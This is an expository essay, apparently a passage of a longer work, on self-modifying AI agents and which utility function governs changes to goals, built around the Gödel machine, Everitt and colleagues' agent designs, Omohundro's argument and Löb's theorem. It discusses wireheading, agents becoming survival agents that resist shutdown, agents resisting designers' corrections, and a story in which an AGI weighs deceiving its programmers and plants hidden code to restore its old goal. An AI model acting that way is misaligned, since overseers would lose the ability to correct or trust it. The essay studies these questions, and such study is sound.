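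Another rewrite could install the same constant and pass. Suppose it leaves the problem solver alone, so the machine keeps choosing moves as before. Updating a constant takes no time, so each game takes 900 cycles, and the machine plays 1,322 games and wins 661. F0 scores that future at 701, higher than the future in which the machine adopts F1. After the switch, no further rewrite could pass, because the score would be 1,000 with or without it. The switch itself can still pass under F0 if the machine already plays well enough, because F0 scores a new function only by what the machine will do once it has it.

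This test prevents rewrites that go against the machine's current utility function, but it cannot improve a poor utility function. If u counts reward signals rather than games actually won, a rewrite that makes the board software report false wins can pass. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one pleasure-giving action forever. In such a case, he writes, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

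### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

The machine ignores any useful rewrite that it cannot prove useful. Some proofs are too long for it to find in its lifetime. Others do not exist, because any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem.

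*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same problem affects any automatic gate that always reaches a decision on whether to replace program p with program q, even if the gate doesn't rely on proofs. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a q exists. If the gate accepts q, it accepts a program that scores no better than p, and if it rejects q, it rejects an improvement. So no such gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

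The Gödel machine avoids bad rewrites by accepting only those it can prove are improvements, but it also misses good ones. Moser and colleagues show that, under this score, it misses infinitely many. A computer can list every rewrite the machine could accept by going through all possible proofs. No computer can list every true improvement, because it would have to confirm that certain programs never output 1, and some of those programs run forever. If the machine missed only finitely many improvements, a computer could list every true improvement by adding the missed ones to the list of acceptable rewrites.

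Schmidhuber argues that results of this kind matter little, because they cover infinitely many possible cases and a machine with a limited life will meet only a limited number of events. The machine also doesn't have to calculate the utility of either future, only prove which is higher. This is often easy, for example when a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to make. He adds that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much about it either. This last reply is less convincing, because engineers routinely improve programs by testing them, without proofs.

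*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The user sets a limit on the probability that the machine will ever accept a rewrite that is not an improvement. The paper's guarantee that utility will not fall applies only to a fixed utility function, so it does not cover a machine that replaces that function. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which also rewrites its own code, relies on benchmarks instead.

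A test with a time limit can lead to worse programs even if every verdict is correct. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each solves one more task within the time limit than the last, but one fewer overall. With six tasks, the first program solves all six but none within the limit, so its test score is 0. After three accepted rewrites, the test score is 3, and the number of tasks solved has fallen from 6 to 3. The timed test was the function used to approve each rewrite, whatever the designers had in mind.

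The other weak point is the assumption that the axioms are consistent. Anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms, including the target theorem for every candidate, so a machine that had them could adopt whichever rewrite it first proved useful, however harmful. The machine cannot rule this out by proving its axioms consistent, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a self-modifying agent cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. Löb's theorem makes it similarly difficult for an agent to trust a successor. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that, in one logical model, a naively designed agent either puts off an important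 task forever through faulty reasoning or cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites.

### Changes that are merely no worse

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, which replaces > with ≥. The machine then changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that setting off now and leaving the details until later is at least as good as carrying on as before.

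The relaxed version also allows changes of goal that leave the expected F0 score the same. Suppose the chess machine's expected F0 score is 540 points whether it opens its next game with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. Let FK be F0 plus half a point for the king's pawn opening in that game, and FQ be F0 plus half a point for the queen's pawn opening. If the machine loses no games by switching, its expected F0 score is 540 whether it switches to FK, switches to FQ or keeps F0. The strict theorem therefore rules out both switches, while the relaxed theorem allows them.

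If the searcher finds the proof for FK first, the machine adopts FK and expects 540.5 points. By FK, changing to FQ would give only 540, so the machine rejects the change. If the searcher had found the proof for FQ first, the machine would have adopted FQ and rejected FK. F0 permitted both outcomes, and the order of the search determined which one occurred.

The strict version also leaves some ties unresolved. It excludes a tie between changing and not changing, but two different rewrites can be equally good and both better than waiting. The machine then adopts whichever rewrite it first proves to be better than waiting.

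If the current utility function is a constant, such as 1,000, the relaxed theorem holds for every rewrite, because 1,000 ≥ 1,000, and the proof is very short. Under the strict theorem, the same machine could never have changed its software.

### Endorsement and determination in the Gödel machine

The endorsement claim holds for the machine's first rewrite because Schmidhuber built it into the target theorem. Anyone can read u in the axioms before the machine makes a choice, so the claim is not true merely by definition here. But it is about how u ranks the options given the machine's beliefs, which here are its axioms. If the axioms are false, the machine may adopt a change that leads to less of what u measures. If they are inconsistent, the machine can prove both that switching is better and that it is worse, so there is no definite ranking for the claim to describe.

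Premise 2 of the regress argument, that the agent always takes the action its function ranks highest, is false of the Gödel machine. Its problem solver may choose poor actions, and the machine may keep its old software even when a better rewrite exists. The endorsement claim still holds because it requires only that the utility function in force approve the changes the machine makes, even if the machine misses others the function would approve.

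Later rewrites are less secure, because the first one may replace the target theorem or remove the proof searcher. Schmidhuber notes in *2006* (2007), his short history of AI, that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be globally optimal. Zhang and colleagues conclude more generally that no rule inside such a program is permanently protected from being rewritten by it, and that a rule which must hold unconditionally has to be enforced from outside. F0 therefore justifies the expected course of events as a whole, but a successor without the target theorem could make a change that neither F0 nor the successor's own function would justify.

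On deterministic hardware, earlier conditions do determine every change to the utility function, since the fixed rule computes each state from the previous state and environment. But the initial function, F0, is only a small part of those conditions. Two machines with the same F0 may end up with different functions because one has an extra axiom or because their searchers try proofs in a different order. Schmidhuber also allows for hardware with some randomness, where the design and inputs determine only the probability of each change.

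The machine keeps to F0 only because of how Schmidhuber wrote the target theorem. If he had scored each future with the utility function in force in that future, the chess machine would have found a valid proof that it should adopt the constant function, and would have adopted it.

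## Which utility function judges the change: three agent designs

The Gödel machine keeps to F0 because its target theorem scores every future with the present function and accounts for what the machine will do after the rewrite. Other designs differ on one or both points. Everitt and colleagues compare three, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic, in the paper that contains the chess program with the faulty interface. Given the same F0 and bug, a hedonistic agent has a reason to issue the command that resets its function, an ignorant agent is indifferent, and a realistic agent has a reason not to issue it.

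Everitt and colleagues wanted to find out which agents try to preserve their goals. They started from a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed that any sufficiently intelligent system will do so, since it is more likely to achieve its goals if its later versions share them.

### Actions that include a choice of utility function

In their model of utility modification, every action combines a move in the outside world with a choice of the utility function that the agent will have on the next step. The chess program might choose (Knight F3, F0), which moves the knight and keeps the function, or (Knight F3, constant 1), which makes the same move and replaces the function. It has to choose a function on every step, even if it always chooses the one it already has.

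The model assumes an agent with more power than a real one would have. The agent can adopt any utility function at any step, and it knows in advance which actions change its function. This assumption doesn't weaken a safety result, because if an agent with every option avoids harmful changes, an agent with fewer options has fewer chances to make them. Everitt and colleagues leave for later work agents that must learn from experience which of their actions alter their code.

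They also assume modification independence, meaning that the agent's beliefs, like its utility functions, ignore the record of past modifications. The chess program's probabilities for its opponent's replies may depend on the moves so far, but not on which utility functions the program has adopted. Everitt and colleagues describe this as mainly a technical assumption, which is reasonable as long as the agent's internals have some integrity. But it excludes an opponent who can read the program's code and plays differently once the program has changed it.

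In a parallel model, the agent chooses its next policy directly and its utility function stays the same. A robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code changes its policy, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer also changes its policy. For ignorant and realistic agents, a new utility function matters only because it leads to a new policy, so results about policy changes also apply to utility function changes.

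### Three value functions

Take the agent's choice on step 1. Let u1 be the function in force, which is F0, and let u2, u3 and so on be the functions it will have on later steps. Let h1, h2 and h3 be the histories at the end of steps 1, 2 and 3, and let γ be the discount factor. The value of an action is then

Hedonistic: E_fixed[u2(h1) + γ·u3(h2) + γ²·u4(h3) + …]

Ignorant: E_fixed[u1(h1) + γ·u1(h2) + γ²·u1(h3) + …]

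Realistic: E_changing[u1(h1) + γ·u1(h2) + γ²·u1(h3) + …]

E is an expected value, and the subscripts mark two ways the agent can predict its future actions. With E_fixed, the agent predicts that it will keep following its current policy, even after an action that replaces that policy. With E_changing, it predicts each action from the policy it will have at that time.

A hedonistic agent scores each step with the function it has just adopted. An ignorant agent scores every step with its present function, but overlooks that a new function will change its actions. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but accounts for this change. The same formulas apply on later steps, with u1 replaced by the function the agent has at that point.

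Suppose the chess program earns 0.5 a step on average while it tries to win. Rewards depend partly on whether its moves are legal, so after switching to the constant function it might still earn 0.1 a step by the old standard. These rates are invented and replace the totals of 4 and 0.5 in the earlier example. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady reward adds up to ten times its amount per step.

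| Design | Keeps F0 | Switches to the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

These totals start on the step after the switch, but the formulas also count the step on which the program issues the command. If the program still earns 0.5 on that step, the realistic total for switching is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The other figures stay the same, because the hedonistic rule already scores that step with the new function.

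The ignorant agent expects 5 from switching because it mispredicts its own behaviour. It imagines that it will keep playing to win with the constant function in its memory, and F0 gives that imagined future the maximum score. Once it has switched, every move looks equally good to it, and it earns 0.1 a step.

### Why a hedonistic agent switches

Theorem 14 in the paper states that, whatever has happened so far, no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that adopts the constant function 1 on every step. This is because no total can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the chess example. Such a policy reaches that limit by scoring 1 on every step, whatever moves it makes on the board.

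The hedonistic formula uses E_fixed, so this agent also fails to foresee its own change in behaviour. But Everitt and colleagues point out that it would still switch if it predicted its later moves correctly, because the constant function assigns those moves a utility of 1 as well.

The constant function may not be the only best choice. The program could also total 10 by adopting a function that gives 1 whenever its latest submission was "Knight F3", then submitting "Knight F3" forever. A hedonistic agent would gain nothing from a change if its F0 already gave it 1 on every step, but a chess program that sometimes loses does have something to gain.

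The first function, u1, does not appear in the hedonistic formula except as one of the functions the agent could choose as u2. If the paperclip machine and the chess program were hedonistic agents, and both could get the maximum by adopting the constant, neither machine's original goal would count against doing so. One participant in the online exchange had this kind of agent in mind when he said the machine could adopt whichever function would yield the most utility.

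Everitt and colleagues worry most about what such an agent does afterwards. In the worst case it becomes a survival agent, whose only goal is to continue existing so that it can keep collecting its maximum score. They compare it to a computer virus, a very simple survival agent that can already be hard to stop. In a milder case the agent is indifferent to being shut down. They do not work out the conditions for each outcome, but much seems to depend on how the new function scores the steps after a shutdown. If it gives them 0, a shutdown after ten steps cuts the total from 10 to about 6.5, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. If it returns 1 for those steps too, a shutdown does not reduce the total.

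### Why an ignorant agent may do anything

Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in which successor they install at one point. This is because the agent predicts its later moves from its current policy in both cases, and neither its beliefs nor its utility function depends on which successor it installed.

An ignorant agent that is optimal by its own value function may therefore modify itself on any step or on none. Suppose the chess program settles ties by choosing the option that comes first alphabetically. If the programmer named the two commands "keep" and "reset", the program keeps F0 forever. If the programmer named the second command "change" instead, the program's first move destroys its ability to play chess. F0 and the program's beliefs about the opponent are the same in both cases.

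Everitt and colleagues expect such ignorance in agents whose designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world. An agent with an accurate model of its own code can still be ignorant in their sense if it was not designed to use that model when comparing actions. The rover that drives into a rock may have the relevant facts in its memory, but it is still ignorant if it leaves out the damage to its computer when predicting what it will do next.

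### What a realistic agent will and won't change

If an agent's first policy, π1, is optimal by the realistic value function for u1, then by Theorem 16 the policy in force at every later step chooses an action exactly as good, by u1, as the one π1 would have chosen. This theorem is the basis for the earlier claim that a foresighted program does not drift away from F0 through a chain of approved steps.

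The proof is by induction. On step 1 the agent uses π1, so the claim holds. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally up to some later step and now considers a successor that would blunder after one reply from the opponent. If it made the same move but installed π1 instead, it would do better after that reply and at least as well after every other. An agent that chooses optimally therefore doesn't install the blundering successor.

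The argument works only if the agent gives every possible reply a probability above zero, however small. The model assumes that it does. If the blunder loses 2 points and the reply that provokes it has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.0018, which is enough to rule the successor out. If the agent thought the reply impossible, the expected loss would be zero and the successor would seem acceptable.

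The theorem has another gap of this kind because it holds only for the actions the agent actually takes. A successor might plan to resign immediately in any game it opens by advancing the rook's pawn. If it never opens that way, the plan has no effect on its F0 score, and a realistic agent has no reason to reject it. Everitt and colleagues note that such plans should never affect what the agent does.

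The theorem also does not imply that a realistic agent keeps F0 itself. The agent could adopt a function that gives half of every F0 score, because this ranks all futures in the same order. It could even adopt an artificial function that rewards each action its best policy prescribes. The chess program would then follow a list of instructions for winning, although its new function would not refer to wins at all. This change is no worse under F0 because the program plays the same moves. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe optimal realistic policies as "essentially" non-modifying, and the word "essentially" matters if one thinks that the content of a goal is more than the behaviour it produces.

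The model also leaves out changes that help the agent. An appendix to the paper proves that for any policy that changes its own code, some policy that only chooses moves in the outside world has the same realistic value, so the agent can score just as well under F0 without modifying itself. The Gödel machine gained 95 points by replacing a slow scoring function with a faster one, but the same rewrite would gain nothing in this model because computation takes no time.

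Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because they measure performance by expected F0 score, which is what a realistic agent maximises. If F0 is a poor statement of what the designers wanted, the theorem implies that the agent will keep it and resist their attempts to correct it. If the agent is supposed to learn a better function, it may modify itself to stop learning.

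Exploration, where an agent tries actions that look second-best in case its beliefs are wrong, raises a similar problem. Suppose the designers make the chess program play a random move one time in twenty, and this lowers its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.48 a step and its expected total from 5 to 4.8. A realistic program that could switch off the random moves would do so, and might then never discover that it had misjudged its opponent. The designers would regret this change even though it scores higher under F0.

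A realistic agent also has to predict how it will behave after the change, whereas the model gives the agent that prediction. Fallenstein and Soares found problems with agents that must prove their rewrites safe, so building a realistic agent may be much harder than writing down its value function.

### Hibbard's proof and its rule for ties

An earlier result looks similar to Theorem 16. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, asked whether an agent whose utility function kept it from deceiving itself might replace that function with one that did not. He described a self-modifying agent as a policy that takes a history h and returns both an action a′ and the policy π′ to use next. The value of a policy π after h is

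v(π, h) = u(h) + γ·v(π′, ha′),

where ha′ is the history extended by the action, and a further formula averages over the observations that might follow. The same u scores every step, and later actions come from later policies, so in the terms of Everitt and colleagues this is a realistic value function.

Hibbard's agent always picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value. His Proposition 4 states that this agent always picks itself as the next policy. He argues by contradiction. If another policy were worth more after some action, it would have to be worth more after at least one of the observations that could follow. After that observation, the other policy would choose an action and successor worth more than the pair Hibbard's agent would choose, which is impossible because his agent chooses the most valuable pair.

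The proposition assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends the last assumption by arguing that an agent has no reason to change itself for no gain, and he cites Schmidhuber's strict target theorem as a precedent.

Everitt and colleagues object that too much depends on the rule for ties. Proposition 4 shows that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but not that all optimal policies behave well, and they point out that ignorant agents also have an optimal policy that never modifies itself. The ignorant chess program scores keeping and switching at 5 each, so it keeps F0 forever if it changes only for a strict gain. An equally optimal ignorant program with a different rule for ties ruins its own play. Under Theorem 16, a realistic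 agent can break ties in any way and still never makes a change that would make it act worse by F0.

This criticism seems fair to me, and it matters for the regress argument. To show that F0 settles what happens to itself, one has to show that F0 counts against the harmful changes, and a proof that one well-behaved policy exists can't show this.

Hibbard also argues that his agent can improve the beliefs it uses to predict the environment, despite his result that it never modifies itself. It does this by looking back at its history, a kind of learning his framework already includes. It can't judge a better predictor by looking forward, because it would have to make that judgement with the predictor it already has. But he thinks the agent should evaluate a utility function by looking forward. His agent can therefore revise its beliefs without limit while its utility function stays the same.

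### When the environment can read or write the code

Hibbard excluded environments with access to the agent's program because an earlier paper had shown that they raise separate problems. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, let the environment read the agent's code but not alter it. They tested whether various agents would modify themselves to their own detriment, and named this test the Simpleton Gambit.

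LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes the offer as a reward larger than the agent could get in any other way, on condition that the agent makes itself unable to do anything but repeat some default action. A utility maximiser accepts. If the chess program expects 5 from playing on and the environment will give a simpleton a reward of 1 on every step, accepting is worth 10. A realistic agent accepts too, because the 10 comes from F0. When the hedonistic agent compared 10 with 5, its 10 came from the new function.

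The offer may be false, and an agent that has made itself a simpleton can't recover from the mistake. If a false offer leaves the chess program with nothing, it expects to gain by accepting whenever it gives the offer a probability p above one half, since 10p is then more than 5. Even if the offer proves false, accepting was the better choice under F0, given what the agent believed at the time.

Everitt and colleagues rule out offers like this by assuming that percepts do not depend on modifications. If the environment gives the agent something in return for the modification itself, that assumption is false and Theorem 16 doesn't apply. Under the realistic rule, the agent still chooses what F0 ranks highest, but that may now be to stop pursuing F0.

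In the companion paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment write the agent's code as well. On each step, the agent proposes the code it wants to run next, and the environment returns the code that will run. The agent scores the future with its original utility function and predicts each later action from the code that will be in place at that point. The agent's code also controls a delusion box, which can replace the reward signal before it reaches the agent.

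Ring and Orseau then consider a simple case in which the environment can return only the original code or a simpleton that sets the signal to 0. The original agent sets the box to report a reward of 1 on every step, so its reward is 1 exactly when its original code is still running. A survival agent scores its situation the same way. The two agents also have the same horizon, so their best behaviour is the same. Ring and Orseau offer this as an argument, not a rigorous proof, and suggest that real-world reinforcement-learning agents could behave the same way under reasonable circumstances.

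Unlike the hedonistic agent, which became a survival agent by adopting a constant utility function, this agent keeps its original function. That function refers only to reward, but the agent ends up guarding the code because the reward depends on it. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, Theorem 16 doesn't rule this out, because it covers changes to the function, not to its input.

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy concluded, contrary to what many others believed, that wireheading remained an unsolved problem in rational self-improving machines above a certain capacity. None of these proofs refutes him if wireheading includes false inputs as well as edits to the utility function.

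### From an earlier function to an earlier process

The endorsement claim holds for a realistic agent. The agent uses F0 to compare its options, even though F0 may rank some of them equally and the agent may be wrong about their consequences.

The hedonistic program behaves like the program that compared the 4 with the 10, whose design determined a switch that F0 didn't endorse. The hedonistic program's earlier design still governs it, but through its evaluation rule rather than its earlier utility function.

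The ignorant program satisfies the endorsement claim only according to its own faulty forecast, in which switching and keeping both score 5. In a correct forecast, switching would score 1 and keeping would score 5. Because the program's utility function rates the two options equally, the choice depends on its tie-breaking rule.

A defender of the regress argument could reply that "earlier reward function" is too narrow and should be "earlier reward process", which would include the function, the evaluation rule, the agent's beliefs and its way of breaking ties. Each change would then come from a process that existed before it, and the designer supplied the first process.

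Whether this helps depends on how broadly "process" is defined. If it covers everything that leads to a change, the thesis is true of the Mars rover that hits a rock and of a program that loses its utility function in a power cut. The thesis is then just the claim that changes have causes, which few people doubted, and it no longer involves reward.

A narrower version is more interesting. For the hedonistic agent, let G be the total that its formula adds up,

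G = u2(h1) + γ·u3(h2) + γ²·u4(h3) + …

G is a fixed rule for scoring whole runs, including the agent's choices of function. It stays the same when the agent adopts the constant, and it gives 10 to switching and 5 to keeping. If G replaces F0, the endorsement claim is true again. Unlike the function that rewards an agent for whatever it happens to do, G is not an empty invention, because a programmer could find it in the code before the program made a move and use it to predict that the program would exploit the bug.

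On this view, the agent never changed the function that governed it, which was G. F0 was a setting that served as an input to G, much as the knight's position is an input to the chess program, and replacing F0 was a move like any other. This description of the hedonistic agent is coherent, and I think it is the best form of the regress argument for this case. But it abandons the idea that made the argument appealing, that an agent's original goal decides its later goals. The designer typed in F0 hoping for good chess, and G would have led to the same result if the designer had typed in a different function.

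Even the narrower version doesn't cover the ignorant agent. Its comparison ends in a tie, and it switches because ties are broken alphabetically. One can count this tie-breaking rule as part of the "earlier reward process", but then that process can produce a change that no judgement about reward favoured.

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, no action can replace the evaluation rule, but a real program might be able to rewrite that too. The chess figures extend to this case. A realistic program with F0 that considers becoming hedonistic predicts that its successor would adopt the constant function and play badly. That future is worth 1 under F0, against 5 if the program stays realistic, so it declines. A hedonistic program that considers becoming realistic judges each future by the utility function it would have there. If it adopts the constant function at the same time, it expects 10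 whether or not it stays hedonistic, so it has no reason to keep its evaluation rule.

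## Goals that recommend keeping themselves and goals that recommend their own replacement

A realistic chess program with F0 has no reason to change how it judges the future, while a hedonistic one has no reason to keep its present function. An agent has reflective stability if, on examining its own design, it has no reason by its own standards to change it. For a utility function u, this is a fixed-point condition. Let V_u(f) be the score that u gives to the future the agent expects if it adopts the function f. Then u is stable if

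V_u(u) ≥ V_u(f) for every function f that the agent could adopt.

A fixed point is a value that an operation returns unchanged, as squaring 1 gives 1. Here the operation takes a reward function and returns one of the successors that function ranks highest. If a reward function u is stable, the operation can return u itself.

Whether a function is stable depends on the agent's options and predictions. In the earlier chain of three functions, F0 was unstable for the short-sighted program but stable for the foresighted one, as long as that program couldn't delete the command that changes functions. A constant function meets the stability condition with a tie for every f, so it gives the agent no reason to keep or replace it.

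Under the assumptions of Everitt and colleagues, every utility function is stable for a realistic agent. They assume, among other things, that no utility function refers to the agent's modifications of itself and that the environment does not react to those modifications. If either assumption fails, a goal can recommend its own replacement.

### Omohundro's argument and its exceptions

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on his 2008 paper, Omohundro (2009) starts from the lasting effects of self-modification. An agent that speeds up its algorithms performs better at every later step, but if it slightly alters its goals by mistake, it may act badly by its original standards from then on. He therefore expects a capable system to study itself closely before it changes anything, and to state its goals explicitly so that later versions will serve them.

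Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. An arsonist suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. After the change, the agent would work against everything it had tried to achieve. It decides by its present utility function, which scores that future very low, so it refuses. Omohundro concludes that almost every sufficiently powerful system will protect its utility function, whatever the function is about.

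Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all arise because a physical machine has to store its function somewhere. One is a function that refers to its own stored copy. Suppose u counts the future time during which the function in the agent's memory has the value zero. The agent maximises u by overwriting the stored copy with a function that always returns zero. Omohundro calls this obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build it. Designers might be more tempted by the reverse, a function that penalises changes to the agent's own code. He thinks this would fail because the agent could build a second layer of software on top of the first and edit only the new layer.

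An agent can also do better by deleting part of its reward function to free storage. In an invented example, a program's function has a long section about draughts, and deleting it frees enough memory to win 3 more games of chess, worth one point each. If somebody then asks the program to play draughts, it loses 50 points because the section is missing. If the probability of such a request is p, deletion gains 3 − 50p points on average, so deletion scores higher under F0 when p is below 0.06. Omohundro thinks this case is unlikely to matter much.

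The remaining exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves other agents. An agent may deter an attack by adding a term to its function that rewards revenge, even when revenge would leave the agent worse off, and then showing the new function to the potential attacker.

Omohundro does not count wireheading as another exception. If a chess robot's function is defined as the number in its register of games won, the robot will increase that number directly and stop playing. Its designers would not want this, but the robot's function stays the same.

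### A function worth adopting in public

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop Shulman's exception at length in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's. In one of their games, Alice moves first and can play Nice or Mean. The AGI would benefit if she played Nice, so it promises to reward her for doing so.

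F0 is the number of paperclips the agent ends up with. Suppose the reward uses up 3 of the agent's paperclips. F1 also counts paperclips, but subtracts 10 if the agent breaks a promise. The payoffs below are invented to fit the game.

| What happens | Score by F0 | Score by F1 | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Mean | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Alice plays Nice, agent pays | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Alice plays Nice, agent doesn't pay | 8 | −2 | 0 |

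Once Alice has played Nice, an agent with F0 scores keeping the reward at 8 and paying her at 5, so it keeps the reward. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, which gets her 1 instead of 0, and the agent ends up with 2 paperclips. An agent with F1 pays her, because F1 penalizes keeping the reward and scores it at −2, compared with 5 for paying. If Alice can see that F1 is in force, she plays Nice and the agent gets 5 paperclips. F0 therefore scores a switch to F1 that Alice can see at 5 and keeping F0 at 2, so it recommends its own replacement. Any penalty above 3 for keeping the reward would have the same effect.

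Miller and colleagues ask why the agent doesn't keep F0 and simply pay Alice, if paying her leads to more paperclips. Alice chooses her move based on what she expects the agent to do afterwards, and an agent that still has F0 will keep the reward. The paper's example is a villain with a brain scanner who threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it changes its utility function. The best behaviour by the old function then includes changing it.

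A switch of this kind usually requires that the agent care how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its reward function. The agent would do even better by fooling Alice, since an unpaid reward scores 8 under F0. Suppose she detects a fake switch with probability d and then plays Mean. Faking is then worth 8(1 − d) + 2d = 8 − 6d. If d is above one half, this is less than 5, so a real switch scores higher under F0 than a fake one.

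The paper opens with a story in which an AGI makes this calculation. The AGI cares only about paperclips, and when it reaches roughly human intelligence, its programmers consider turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. It could pretend to have changed, but it judges the risk of exposure too high. So it changes its reward function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. Later it gives a third of the weight to humanity, and it rewrites the function's code so that people can read it more easily.

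Reputation can sometimes serve the same purpose as a new function, because an agent that expects to deal with many people has a reason to keep its word. Miller and colleagues point out that the power to change functions weakens this reason. An agent that has cheated Alice can visibly adopt F1 before it meets the next person, so it loses less by cheating. Refusing to adopt F1 also becomes suspicious. They compare it to entering a business negotiation after declining to cast a spell that everyone knows would force you to tell the truth.

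Complete honesty can still leave an agent worse off. In another of their games, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An AGI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. Suppose the AGI loses 2 in a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed. The honest AGI loses 5 on average, while one known to be capable of lying loses only 2, because the attacker can't rely on what it says and raids the fields. An agent judging by F0 would therefore reject the honest function here, although it would welcome one that kept promises to Alice.

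The adopted function may even penalise something that F0 rewards. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could visibly adopt an intense dislike of green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and F0 rewards paperclips of every colour.

### Whether the original aim still explains the change

One may object that nothing fundamental has changed in these stories, because the agent adopted F1 only to get more paperclips. *Moral Prisoners*, a blog post on the prisoner's dilemma, supports this objection. In the dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In the post, each prisoner can adopt a distaste for being the only one to betray. If both know about the change, neither gains by betraying a partner who cooperates.

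The prisoners use their current functions to choose their new ones. The post argues that an agent should never hand this choice to some other function. The agent could already reach any of the same functions by choosing with its original one, and choosing with a different one might lead to a result that works against the original goal.

The objection is right about why the change occurs. The endorsement claim holds in the game with Alice. An observer who knew F0 and the payoffs could predict that the agent would look for a penalty above 3. F1 is an instrument in the same way that a signed contract is.

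However, a contract doesn't change the signer's goals. The prisoner in the blog post keeps the original function and uses it to choose a function for each new game. Miller and colleagues' AGI overwrites its original function, F0, with F1, and no part of the machine then uses F0 to compare actions. The agent has F1 because of F0, but F1 guides what it does next.

Suppose the AGI in the story has become powerful enough to do as it likes. It can turn everything into paperclips, for a score of 100 on paperclips and 0 on human welfare, or it can share the world, for 60 on each. F0 prefers the first outcome by 100 to 60. F1, which averages the two scores, gives them 50 and 60. Going back to F0 would lead to the first outcome, so F1 scores a return at 50 and staying at 60. F0 recommended the switch to F1, but F1 does not recommend the switch back. (These scores are invented too.)

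While it still had F0, the AGI could have approved the arrangement with full knowledge of this. If the programmers would otherwise have turned it off, the choice was between 60 paperclips and none. The best plan under F0 would have been to hide a program that later restored F0, even though the AGI would by then oppose the change. In the story, the AGI suspects its earlier self of having done this and searches its own code for the program. It even considers destroying itself to prevent a return to F0. Miller and colleagues note that the effort such searches take makes a switch less attractive in the first place, and that other agents will trust the AGI less if they fear a hidden reversal.

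Later events can also lead the agent to a choice that F0 would never have accepted. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a function that gives half its weight to each product. They unexpectedly meet a stronger AGI that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its function. Suppose war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while surrender would lead to no paperclips and 30 thumbtacks. The shared function scores war at 10 and surrender at 15, so both allies surrender, even though F0, the paperclip maximiser's original function, scores war at 10 and surrender at 0.

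Foresight prevented this kind of loss in the chain of three functions, but it doesn't help an agent that doesn't know the third AGI exists. To guard against this, Miller and colleagues suggest adding a clause to the new function that heavily penalises any further change that would be worse by the original function. But the switch is worth less as a commitment the more firmly F0 governs later changes, and the thumbtack maximiser has less reason to trust an ally that might use the clause to stop valuing thumbtacks.

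Competition could reduce F0's influence much further. Miller and colleagues describe an environment in which many AGIs share the same technology, compete for resources they need to survive, and die if they fall slightly behind. If they also fail to agree on limits, each has to devote almost all of its function to influencing the others. The paper suggests they might all end up with nearly the same function. If they did, someone who knew the environment could predict an agent's final function fairly well without knowing F0. The determination claim would still hold, but the final function would depend mostly on the circumstances.

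### Löb's theorem

An agent may also fail to approve a successor that has exactly the same goal. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. Claims about T's proofs can be stated in T itself, such as "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. Löb showed that T can prove its own reliability on φ, meaning "if T proves φ, then φ is true", only if it can already prove φ.

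The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If T proves S, then φ", and suppose T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ".

1. If T proves S, it can also prove that it has proved S. Combining this with S itself gives a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
2. T vouches for itself about φ, so it can go one step further and prove "if T proves S, then φ".
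3. That statement is S, so T has now proved S.
4. T can verify that it has proved S, and by step 2 it follows that φ.

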